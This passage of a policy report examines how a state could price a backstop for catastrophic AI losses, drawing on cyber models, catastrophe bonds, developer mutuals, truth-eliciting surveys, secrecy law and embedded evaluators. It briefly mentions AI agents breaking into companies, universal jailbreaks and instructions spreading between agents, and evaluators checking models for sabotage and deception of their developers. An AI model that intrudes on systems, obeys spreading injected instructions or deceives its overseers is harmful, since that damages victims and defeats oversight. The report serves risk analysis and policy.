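| Guidewire Cyence | $1 billion to $3 billion |

These estimates range from $300 million to $3 billion, even though the event had already happened. Guy Carpenter later wrote that losses were smaller than the market had first expected. Engineers restored 90 percent of the systems within 12 hours, and many policies pay nothing for the first 4 to 12 hours of an outage. The cost to insurers therefore depended as much on these waiting periods as on the technical failure. An estimate for a state backstop would be similarly sensitive to the backstop's wording, but the state could settle that wording before requesting the estimate.

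Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage caused $5.4 billion in direct losses to Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, and that insurance would cover only 10 to 20 percent of them, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*. A model built to predict insurers' claims would leave out most of the harm that victims might ask an AI developer, and then the state, to pay for.

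CyberCube's model implies that insurers should expect a loss the size of the CrowdStrike outage every two to six years (Artemis' *CyberCube estimates insured losses from CrowdStrike event at $400m to $1.5bn*). Yet CyberCube also said the outage could be the largest insured loss from a single event in 20 years of cyber insurance. The market was far smaller for most of those years, so the same outage would have cost insurers less. This partly explains the apparent conflict, but it also makes the lack of comparable losses in that period poor evidence for checking the model.

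CrowdStrike's faulty update was an accident, and the models had concentrated on attacks. Guy Carpenter noted afterwards that the modelling firms offered little for such accidents and urged them to add more. Their catalogues had barely covered the type of event that became one of the largest cyber events on record. The firms can add such events after one has happened, but under a state backstop the public would pay for the first AI catastrophe missing from their catalogues.

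Later estimates are not much narrower. After an Amazon Web Services outage in October 2025, CyberCube expected insured losses of $38 million to $581 million, probably towards the lower end (Insurance Post's *CyberCube expects AWS outage to have ‘moderate’ insurance impact*).

### What an AI model still lacks

Serious work on AI catastrophe models began only this year. In a briefing on the first half of 2026, CyberCube urged cyber modellers to start including AI, because many insured companies could come to depend on the same computing, cloud and model providers. In September it presented a framework for measuring AI risk across many lines of insurance (CyberCube, 2026). *AI Catastrophe Risk*, the paper by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum that sets out the framework, sorts AI events into six families. This sorting is a start on the event part of a model, but a state would also need to know how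 often events in each family occur.

Trout and colleagues describe several ways one cause could produce losses at many companies. Most companies that build products on a frontier model keep a second provider ready, so an ordinary outage at one provider might cost them little. But a universal jailbreak, or a set of instructions that spreads from one AI agent to another, could affect every provider at once, and then the backup wouldn't protect them. A modeller who treated providers' failures as independent would underestimate the largest losses, as can happen in models of nuclear accidents.

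Losses could also come from many AI agents interacting in ways nobody designed, as trading programs have in sudden market crashes. Trout and colleagues think no more than 50 people in the world study such failures full-time. They add that nobody systematically tracks what share of agents depend on the same models, cloud companies or data sources. A catastrophe model for AI would therefore lack its exposure part too, although governments could fill much of that gap by requiring companies to report what they use.

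The damage is easier to estimate. A long blackout costs a region about the same whether or not the attackers used AI, so modellers can adapt what they know about cyberattacks, pandemics and power failures. For example, Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies have estimated that a major cyberattack on a financial payments system could cost the world economy $3.5 trillion. Their method gives results for 107 countries and three levels of severity, but it measures lost economic output, which a backstop might not cover.

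Trout and colleagues want modelling firms to write many AI scenarios and attach numbers to each, including 1-in-100-year or 1-in-250-year losses and the point at which each layer would start to pay. They also want Britain's insurance supervisor and the Council of Lloyd's to commission this work or press insurers to do it. One co-author works for Moody's Analytics, which could sell the resulting models. The recommendation is still reasonable, but a loss labelled "1 in 250" would look more certain than it was, because that probability would come from judgment.

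### Pricing scenarios as the Treasury does for terrorism

Each year, the US Treasury's Federal Insurance Office describes one terrorist attack in detail and asks insurers what it would cost them. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) want to copy this exercise for AI. The exercise began in 2016, and a year later the Treasury made it compulsory for all but the smallest terrorism insurers. At least 90 percent of the relevant companies respond.

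In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Virginia. At about the same time, others attack a large cloud provider with malicious software. The Treasury gives insurers the coordinates of the crash and tells them to assume that cloud service returns within 168 hours. Each insurer estimates its losses on property, business interruption and disability claims, then calculates how much would fall within its deductible, how much it would share with the government and how much the government would pay. An outside body combines the answers and removes the insurers' names. One modelled attack on nuclear power plants, which released radioactive material, caused losses of more than $240 billion.

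The whole terrorism programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues argue that an AI version would be worth running even if its loss figures were rough, because writing the scenarios would lead officials to think of countermeasures. They also point out that the Treasury can compel insurers to take part. Its 2017 exercise included more than 700 companies, by one estimate, compared with 57 underwriting firms in Lloyd's 2023 scenario exercise.

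The exercise would not produce a premium, because insurers would estimate the cost of an attack but not its likelihood. Carpenter and colleagues expect underwriting discipline to play down the least plausible catastrophes. That seems doubtful here, since an insurer that has to cost an absurd scenario will still produce a figure. The Treasury's fixed assumptions also limit what the estimates can show. If the Treasury told every insurer that cloud service would return in a week, but repairs actually took a month, all the estimates would be too low, however closely they agreed.

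An AI version of the Treasury's exercise would need at least two changes. The government would have to ask for uninsured damage as well as insured losses, and modelling firms might estimate the uninsured damage better than insurers. Insurers in the terrorism exercise have to offer terrorism cover, so their policies capture much of the loss from an attack, but insurers are now excluding AI from many policies. If an AI-assisted blackout caused $100 billion of damage and insurers' policies covered $10 billion of it, an exact copy of the exercise would record only $10 billion. The government could also give several firms the same scenario but let each choose its own assumptions about how far the damage would spread. The range of answers would show how uncertain the estimate was, as it did when Guy Carpenter compared the cyber models.

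Loss estimates depend as much on the choice of scenarios as on the calculations. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), an earlier theoretical paper, argues that the main weakness of current risk analysis is that analysts cannot list the catastrophes frontier AI might cause, partly because people tend to expect only the kinds of disaster they have already seen. It proposes that teams repeatedly write and refine scenarios, and that underwriters then estimate the losses. This should produce a longer list of scenarios, but the list could still omit the worst event without anyone knowing.

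### Would investors give a better estimate?

A catastrophe bond provides an estimate from investors who risk their own money. They put cash into a separate company, which holds it in safe assets and pays them a high yearly return, called the coupon. If a specified disaster happens, the cash pays for the damage and the investors lose it. Reti and Weil's *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes that frontier developers issue these bonds and suggests that regulators could require them to.

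Each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge based on an independent index of its safety practices. Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2 percent of their money in an average year and would want another four to six times that for bearing an unfamiliar risk, which makes the coupon 10 to 14 percent. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could provide $350 million to $500 million of cover. They think this could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, which would fill at most a twentieth of a $100 billion layer.

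The size of the market matters less if the state mainly wants the price for information. But the 2 percent in this example is an assumption, and a government could not easily infer the investors' own estimate from a real coupon. A 12 percent coupon would imply an expected loss of 4 percent a year if investors wanted a reward of twice their expected loss on top of the loss itself, but only 1.7 percent if they wanted a reward of six times their expected loss.

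Investors would also need to know how dangerous each developer was, and they couldn't find out more cheaply than an insurer could. Investors in hurricane bonds usually start from a modelling firm's loss estimate. Reti and Weil would instead give investors in AI bonds the safety index, which would draw on the work of bodies such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute. The surcharge would depend on the index, so the difference between a careful developer's coupon and a careless one's would largely reflect the assessors' opinion. Trout and colleagues list catastrophe bonds, a mutual and a government backstop as possible ways to cover the largest AI risks, but someone would still have to do the underwriting for a bond.

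Reti and Weil argue that a failed bond sale would suggest that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also stay away because they did not trust the trigger, which could be a court judgment, a measurable event or the industry's total losses. They might also dislike a bond that was likely to fail just as their technology shares collapsed, though some could offset this by betting against those shares.

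The most useful bond for a state backstop would pay out only after a disaster of $100 billion or more. Suppose investors put $500 million into it and wanted 5 percent a year, or $25 million, on top of their expected loss. If they thought the chance of such a disaster was 1 in 100 a year, the annual coupon would be $30 million. At 1 in 1,000 it would be $25.5 million, and at 1 in 10,000 it would be $25.05 million. A government could tell from the price if investors thought the danger was very high, but not whether they believed it was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, because a slight change in the return they wanted would hide the difference.

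## Could the developers themselves supply the judgment?

Developers know more about their own models than any insurer or government tester. They see the unfinished versions, the failed safety tests and the near misses, while outsiders depend on what developers choose to tell them. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that, although several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, the public learned of this year's incidents only through independent research and disclosures by developers, government testers and companies that AI agents had broken into. California officials said the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation.

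A state could try to draw on this knowledge in two ways. Developers could own an insurer together and inspect one another, as American nuclear operators do, or they could answer a survey that the state uses to set its fee.

### How nuclear operators inspect one another

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, alongside stricter federal rules. That December the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling later studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies and described its inspections in detail.

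INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other operators for that one inspection. Each inspection took five or six weeks, including two on site. Inspectors watched crews handle simulated emergencies and studied maintenance, training and how managers corrected mistakes. They then graded the site from 1 (best) to 5.

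Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the operators' chief executives, 26 at the time, and told them every site's grade. An executive whose site got a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. A 5 triggered a shutdown, but no site had received a 5 since the late 1980s. INPO did not publish the grades, though it told the NRC about serious problems at particular plants.

The grades also affect insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by the firms it insures, covers damage to its members' own plants and is the only seller of the on-site cover that the NRC requires. NEIL's members must join INPO, according to Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. INPO shares its assessments with NEIL, which uses them as one source of information when it rates each company, as the industry's chief lobbyist told the Senate (Fertel 2009, *Statement for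 the Record*).

NEIL can also demand up to ten times a member's annual premium if it needs more money. The South Texas Project's 2014 policy lists a premium of $4.785 million and an extra charge of up to $47.85 million (Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited's *Primary Property and Decontamination Liability Insurance Policy* (2014)). An accident at one plant could therefore cost every other operator money, as it could through the Price-Anderson industry pool. NEIL has never used this power, but it requires members to have an investment-grade credit rating or post collateral, according to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutuals ratings affirmed*.

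INPO has used its influence forcefully at times. Its president told the oil spill commission that in its first 15 years INPO persuaded some companies to shut down plants or delay opening them. Trout describes a case in which a company ignored warnings, INPO took them to the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

The industry's record improved over the same period. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that a typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year in the 1980s and not at all by 2010. Besides pressure from federal inspectors, operators had a commercial reason to improve, because a plant that rarely breaks down sells more electricity. Average output rose from 63 to 91 percent of the maximum. By contrast, an AI developer that finds a safety problem may have to delay a profitable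 product.

The oil spill commission concluded that self-policing works only as a supplement to government oversight. It cited a voluntary programme that the Securities and Exchange Commission began in 2004, which let large investment banks assess their own risks. In 2008, after banks such as Bear Stearns had misjudged the danger of a fall in house prices, the agency's chairman ended the programme and called it "fundamentally flawed".

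### A mutual for frontier developers

In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (September 2026), Trout, Kvist and Dattani propose a mutual for frontier AI companies. It would enforce safety standards, organize peer reviews of incidents and pool spending on safety research, with the companies' own money at risk. They argue that lawsuits are a poor substitute because courts are slow and most cases end in a settlement drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong. All three have worked at AIUC, which might gain business from such a mutual.

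In his December 2025 article, Trout also wanted the law to bar "pure captives", insurers owned by the one company they insure. A developer with a captive would be judging its own risk. In a mutual, the other owners have a reason to object if a careless member pays too little, because they share its losses.

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes creating the same incentive by law. If a developer could not fully pay for a catastrophe it caused, the other developers would owe the rest. He expects this would lead them to monitor one another and perhaps form mutuals, as many of the largest American law firms have done despite competing for clients.

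If five developers share a $20 billion loss equally, each owes $4 billion, whereas each of 26 members would owe about $770 million. A small mutual therefore gives its members a stronger reason to watch their rivals, but it spreads the loss less. It also lets the developer that caused the disaster pass $16 billion of the loss to the other four. If that developer could have paid the whole amount, sharing the loss cuts its financial incentive to prevent the disaster by 80 percent. The mutual has to detect carelessness and charge for it just to offset the moral hazard it creates.

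### Can rivals judge one another?

When INPO began, most American electricity companies had regional monopolies, so an inspector from Ohio gained little from giving a plant in Georgia a bad grade. AI developers compete for the same customers, so a rival could gain by grading a new model harshly and delaying its release. It could also grade the model leniently in the hope of the same treatment later. Permanent staff with no stake in any developer could do the grading instead, but then the mutual would need to recruit the same outside experts as everyone else, and the developers would supply only information and money.

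Antitrust law is another obstacle. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat price fixing as illegal in itself, but for most other agreements they weigh the benefits to competition against the harm, as Lawfare explains. It is less certain that developers could legally share access to unreleased models than that they could cooperate in simpler ways, and an agreement to pause development is a hard case. If cover were compulsory, a mutual's refusal to insure a new model could have much the same effect as a pause.

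Developers have worried about this for some time. Anthropic has asked regulators which kinds of safety coordination are allowed, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). The Justice Department can give companies a letter saying in advance that it doesn't intend to challenge a planned collaboration, and it did so quickly for medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic. Such a letter makes a lawsuit much less likely but doesn't rule one out (ProMarket). Friedman suggests writing an antitrust exemption into the law. That would be simplest for a backstop, which would need a statute anyway, but the exemption should not let members agree on what they charge their customers.

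Even honest members might agree on a premium that is far too low. Trout suspects that the most successful developers are those that most underestimate the risks. This is a form of the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder at an auction is often the one who overvalued the prize. If so, a mutual of the leading developers would consist of the industry's optimists. Trout, Dattani and Kvist recount that Benjamin Franklin's fire mutual, founded in Philadelphia in 1752, encouraged people to build with brick. Its members had watched wooden houses burn. The nuclear operators founded INPO only after a reactor core had partly melted. AI developers have had no comparable disaster from which to correct their estimates.

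Members would also differ in size. Suppose the largest of five developers earns half of the industry's revenue and the smallest earns 4 percent. If they divide a $20 billion loss by revenue, the largest owes $10 billion and the smallest $800 million, and the largest will probably want half of the votes. If they divide it equally, each owes $4 billion, which might bankrupt the smallest. Friedman would base each share on riskiness, estimated from measures such as computing power, model size and revenue, but these mostly measure a developer's size, not how careful it is.

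The mutual's members would have little reason to price the state's layer, since they wouldn't bear the losses in it. The state could still use the mutual's grades to divide its charge among developers, if members kept reporting their problems candidly once the government saw the grades.

### A survey that sets the fee

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposed that the government insure developers directly. A government agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do. Each year it would survey independent experts, insurers, government testers and the developers themselves about the probabilities. It would typically ask how likely a certain disaster is within a certain time if a developer trains a model with a given amount of computing power.

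The government would use the answers to set a fee for each training run above a size threshold. Cover would be compulsory, and a developer could not train a new frontier model unless it had taken part in the latest survey. The fees could help pay for safety research. The government would add more money to a project when more developers contributed to it.

Trout argues that a survey would cost less than having the government inspect developers and estimate the risks itself. A developer could also reveal how dangerous it thinks a model is without revealing how the model works. And a survey answer, unlike the price of a catastrophe bond, doesn't include an unknown reward for investors.

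Trout criticizes the old nuclear indemnity fees because they did not depend on how carefully a plant was run, but his own fee has a similar weakness if it depends only on computing power. The survey would need separate questions about each company for a careful developer to pay less than a careless one of the same size, and most respondents would know little about most companies.

### Paying for answers nobody can check

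An ordinary survey gives developers no reason to admit that their models are dangerous, and the government can't wait for a catastrophe to find out who was right. Trout would therefore pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent chooses an answer and predicts what share of all respondents will choose each one. An answer earns a reward if it is more common than people predicted. The formula is:

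score = ln(x_k / p_k) + α × Σ x_j ln(q_j / x_j)

Here k is the respondent's answer, and the sum covers every possible answer j. The share of people who gave answer j is x_j, the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for it is p_j, and the respondent's own prediction is q_j. The organizer chooses the positive number α, which sets how much the predictions count. The second part of the score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

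Suppose 100 experts say whether the chance of a $100 billion AI disaster next year is at least 1 in 1,000. They all predict that 15 percent will say yes, but 30 percent do. The scores with α equal to 1 are as follows.

| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Share who gave this answer | 30% | 70% |
| Share everyone predicted | 15% | 85% |
| Score for the answer | +0.69 | −0.19 |
| Score for the prediction | −0.07 | −0.07 |
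| Total | +0.62 | −0.27 |

This does not mean everyone should say yes, because respondents don't know in advance which answer will be surprisingly common. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Suppose the experts start out thinking it equally likely that 30 percent or 10 percent of them hold the alarmed view. An alarmed expert treats her own view as evidence for the higher figure and predicts 25 percent, while a calm expert predicts about 19 percent.

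The alarmed expert therefore expects the group to underestimate how common her view is. If everyone else is honest, each expert does best by being honest too. The alarmed expert can expect an average score of 0.12 if she says yes and −0.07 if she says no, while the calm expert can expect 0.01 for no and −0.20 for yes.

The result assumes that there are many respondents, that they start with similar beliefs about how opinion might be divided, that they expect most of the others to be honest, and that they care only about the score. They also can't know beforehand how the answers will divide. If everyone knew from a recent poll that 30 percent would say yes, both answers would score zero, and honest answers would score no better than dishonest ones. Trout would bar participants from polling experts just before the government's survey. But AI researchers' opinions are already well known from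 published surveys, including one of more than 2,500 experts in 2023.

### Few respondents with money at stake

Five developers are too few for Prelec's original method. If all five predict that 15 percent will say yes and only one does, the actual share is 20 percent, so the yes answer scores +0.29 even though nobody else gave it. Researchers have designed variants for as few as three respondents, but these also assume that respondents have nothing else to gain from the result.

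Trout's solution is to have independent experts greatly outnumber developers. That makes honesty more likely, but it also dilutes the private knowledge that was the reason to include developers. If 95 of 100 respondents are outsiders, the average will mostly reflect what outsiders think.

The developers would still have a reason to lie. Suppose each percentage point of yes answers adds $5 million to every developer's annual fee. A developer that privately thinks the answer is yes saves $5 million by saying no, and loses an expected 0.19 points of score in the earlier example. The government would have to pay more than $26 million per point to make honesty worthwhile. With ten respondents, one answer would change the fee by $50 million, and the government would have to pay about $264 million per point, even if the scores still worked as they do in a large group.

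Trout accepts that the payments might have to be very large. His alternative is to ignore a developer's answer when setting that developer's own fee. The developer would then gain nothing by playing down the risk, but it could exaggerate the risk to raise its rivals' fees.

He argues that this would also discourage collusion. The developers could all lower their fees by agreeing to say no, but each could gain an advantage by secretly saying yes. That incentive is weaker when the same five companies take part in the survey every year, because they can retaliate against a company that breaks the agreement. In the example, if all five said no against their real beliefs, each would save about $20 million a year. Trout would fine colluders heavily and reward whistleblowers. Fines would not help if executives coordinated through public statements about how safe their models are, without making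 an agreement.

Trout says that existing studies of the method fit the theory but that it needs more testing. Even if it worked perfectly, it would reward sincere answers, which might still be wrong.

### Forecasting progress and forecasting catastrophe

The best evidence of how well these groups forecast AI comes from their forecasts of its progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of events. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What they expected in six months tended to happen in six to 18. The table gives some of the forecasts.

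| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd himself) | 94% by September 2026 |
| When AI would complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time | End of 2026 (most forecasters) | April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
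| When AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Forecasters have done better on some questions. In a survey about 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent and the actual score was 40.7 percent, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. The large miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking ability, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Hacking is one of the abilities an underwriter would most need to forecast correctly.

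Todd's comparison seems to favour asking company leaders, but they had a commercial reason to predict rapid progress, and over these 18 months that bias happened to make their forecasts more accurate. A survey that set their fees would instead give them a reason to play down the danger.

Predicting what models will be able to do is also a different skill from predicting a catastrophe, which depends on attackers, defenders and luck as well. Most of the forecasters who underestimated AI's abilities were right that it would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. They also got frequent feedback: Todd writes that he had corrected two mistakes in his method by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved. A 1-in-1,000-year disaster happens too rarely for anyone to correct an estimate of it this way.

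Experts disagree far more about catastrophe. In the 2023 survey, the median respondent put the chance of an extinction-level event caused by AI at 5 percent, but a tenth of respondents put it at 25 percent or more, according to Friedman. He adds that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the risk at 10 to 25 percent and that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, puts it above 50 percent. Technical knowledge evidently produces little agreement on this question. Experts can discuss such risks on a large scale. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months on questions about catastrophic risk, but no one can yet say whose estimates of the worst outcomes were right.

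A state could use developers' forecasts more narrowly, to help the underwriter decide when to review the premium. It could ask each developer to predict its next model's score on a set of hacking tests, then pay developers for accurate predictions once government testers have run the tests. If a review had been scheduled for when most forecasters expected models to complete three-hour tasks, it would have come about eight months late.

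## How could an outside underwriter lawfully see developers' confidential information?

An underwriter could read developers' records instead of asking for forecasts. A developer may legally show most of its own records to anyone it trusts, so its lawyers will worry mainly about who else might then get them. The underwriter will also need to know whether it may use the records to set a price. Both issues depend heavily on whether the underwriter is a government agency or a private company.

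### What the underwriter would ask for

An underwriter would want to see unreleased models, internal test results, incident logs, reports on security weaknesses, and data on who uses each model and for what.

Published documents are a poor substitute for confidential ones. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, in which the company's central estimate was just below 2 and it considered a higher figure than 2 plausible. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. If an underwriter charged more above a factor of 2, Anthropic would seem safely under that threshold to anyone who read only the public version, even though the private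 version showed it was close.

Leaked records could help rivals copy a training method or help attackers use a security flaw that the developer had not yet fixed. They could also give people suing the developer evidence, such as a message in which an engineer warned a manager about the danger. The public has good reason to fear leaks that help attackers, but it may benefit from leaks that give victims the evidence they need.

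Anyone who holds these records becomes a target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed in August that in March attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. Its precautions include limiting which test transcripts each researcher can read and allowing only approved programs to run on its computers. An underwriter would need similar precautions, as would every contractor and reinsurer it sent files to.

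A developer also loses some control once its documents reach a court. In the copyright case that Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, both sides asked to keep so much secret that the judge at first denied every pending request. The court's *Order on Sealing Motions in Bartz et al v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) describes "an epidemic of oversealing" and approves only the parties' later, narrower redactions.

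A confidentiality agreement does little to keep documents out of a lawsuit, because a private promise of secrecy does not excuse anyone from a court order to hand them over. To withhold documents, a developer relies on legal privilege. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications with a lawyer made to get legal advice, and work-product protection covers material prepared because of expected litigation. A company usually loses attorney-client privilege if it shows the document to an outsider, and work-product protection if it shows the document to an opponent. Neither covers the underlying facts, so emailing a server log to a lawyer does not make the log privileged.

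### American secrecy laws

Four sets of federal rules are the most relevant. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose business secrets without legal authority. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records, but agencies can withhold confidential commercial information under exemption 4 and reports on financial institutions under exemption 8. Bank regulators have rules for "confidential supervisory information", such as examination reports and ratings. The protected critical infrastructure information programme covers security information that companies voluntarily give the Department of Homeland Security.

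| Protection | Who may receive the data | May it affect a price? | May a contractor or reinsurer see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade Secrets Act | Federal staff, and others if the law allows | Yes, if the agency has power to set one | Only with legal authority |
| FOIA exemption 4 | The agency, which may refuse public requests | The exemption does not restrict this | The exemption does not decide this |
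| FOIA exemption 8 and bank secrecy rules | Bank supervisors, and the bank's own staff, lawyers and auditors | Yes, the FDIC uses ratings in its premiums | Contractors under set conditions, insurers only with the regulator's permission |
| Protected critical infrastructure information | Homeland Security, and other public bodies working on security | Probably not | Contractors who help with that work, but not reinsurers |

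None of these would fully protect an AI developer. Violators of the Trade Secrets Act face dismissal and up to a year in prison, but the Act generally doesn't reach a contractor's employees. A company also cannot sue under the Act. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that it can only ask a court to review the agency's decision to release the information.

The Supreme Court strengthened Exemption 4 in 2019 in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. Lower courts had allowed agencies to withhold commercial information only if disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The Court rejected that test and held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. An AI agency should therefore make that promise in writing before it receives developers'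 information.

However, exemption 4 covers only information the government obtained from someone else. If an agency tested a model itself and wrote that the model's safeguards were weak, that finding would not clearly qualify, except where it revealed something the developer had supplied. Another exemption protects internal deliberations, but generally not the final decision. An agency could therefore have stronger grounds for withholding a developer's own test results than the grade the agency gave that developer.

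FOIA's exemption 8 would cover a bank's grade, and courts have read that exemption broadly, but an AI developer is not a financial institution. Congress could fill this gap by passing a secrecy law specifically for AI underwriting. Any such law passed since 2009 must cite FOIA's exemption 3, so general confidentiality language would not be enough.

The legal protection for critical infrastructure information bars its use in civil lawsuits without the submitter's consent, and submitting a document does not waive privilege. But the protection applies only to voluntary submissions, so it would not cover records that developers had to hand over to get compulsory insurance. It would also be hard to argue that setting a premium counts as protecting infrastructure.

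### How banks share privileged documents

Under a 2006 law, now section 1828(x) of Title 12 of the US Code, a bank can give its supervisor a privileged document and still withhold it from everyone else. This is the protection that a frontier developer would most want. Sharing the document gives it no new protection, so a plaintiff who could already have obtained it from the bank still can.

The law names the agencies it covers. When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, it did not add the bureau to the list. Banks worried that giving the bureau privileged documents would waive the privilege, and Congress added the bureau in 2012. An AI law would likewise have to name the underwriter and any private company acting for it.

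Bank secrecy rules also keep supervisors' ratings from private insurers. In February 2005 the federal bank agencies warned that some insurers were asking banks for their CAMELS ratings before selling directors' and officers' liability cover. The agencies told banks that disclosing a rating without permission was illegal. The FDIC can use a rating to set its own premium, but a private insurer covering the same bank's managers cannot see it. An AI backstop that copied these rules would give the state good information about the risk in its own layer but withhold that information from insurers in the layers below.

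### European and state rules

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only the data strictly necessary to assess risk and exercise their powers under the Act, and they must delete it once they no longer need it for those purposes. The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate general-purpose models, so some contractors may see confidential material. But the Act's purposes don't include pricing insurance, and an underwriter would want to keep incident records for decades.

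California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, already requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. They must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. These documents are exempt from the state's public records law. Officials may share incident reports with the federal government, the legislature or other state agencies after considering the risk to trade secrets and security. A federal underwriter could therefore receive an incident report, but the law does not provide a similar way to share one with a private insurer. It also has no rule on privilege like the one for banks.

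Under New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, developers will send incident reports to an office in the Department of Financial Services, which also regulates insurers. The reports may help the department judge whether an insurer's prices for AI coverage are sensible, but the Act does not entitle the insurer to read them.

### Access by contract

Outside assessors now work inside two developers under agreements that no law required. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it was commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors.

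Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can demand redactions in predefined categories. These include customer data, attorney-client material and details of model architecture (Сизов, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, 2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic decides what falls within each category (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

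The results so far suggest that giving reviewers deeper access can leave the public with less to read. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR examined the full version of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March. It also checked five redactions that Anthropic planned for the public version, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on a single internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

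METR then studied in much more depth how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what was missing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An underwriter could use that conclusion but could not check the reasoning behind it.

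OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced narrower agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

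Apollo, a lab that studies whether models deceive their developers, has six people inside OpenAI for four months and plans two public reports. OpenAI may redact the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the pilot.

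These limits affect what the assessors can learn as well as what they can publish. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI to have a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more employees and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Nightingale researchers thought the narrower scope could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

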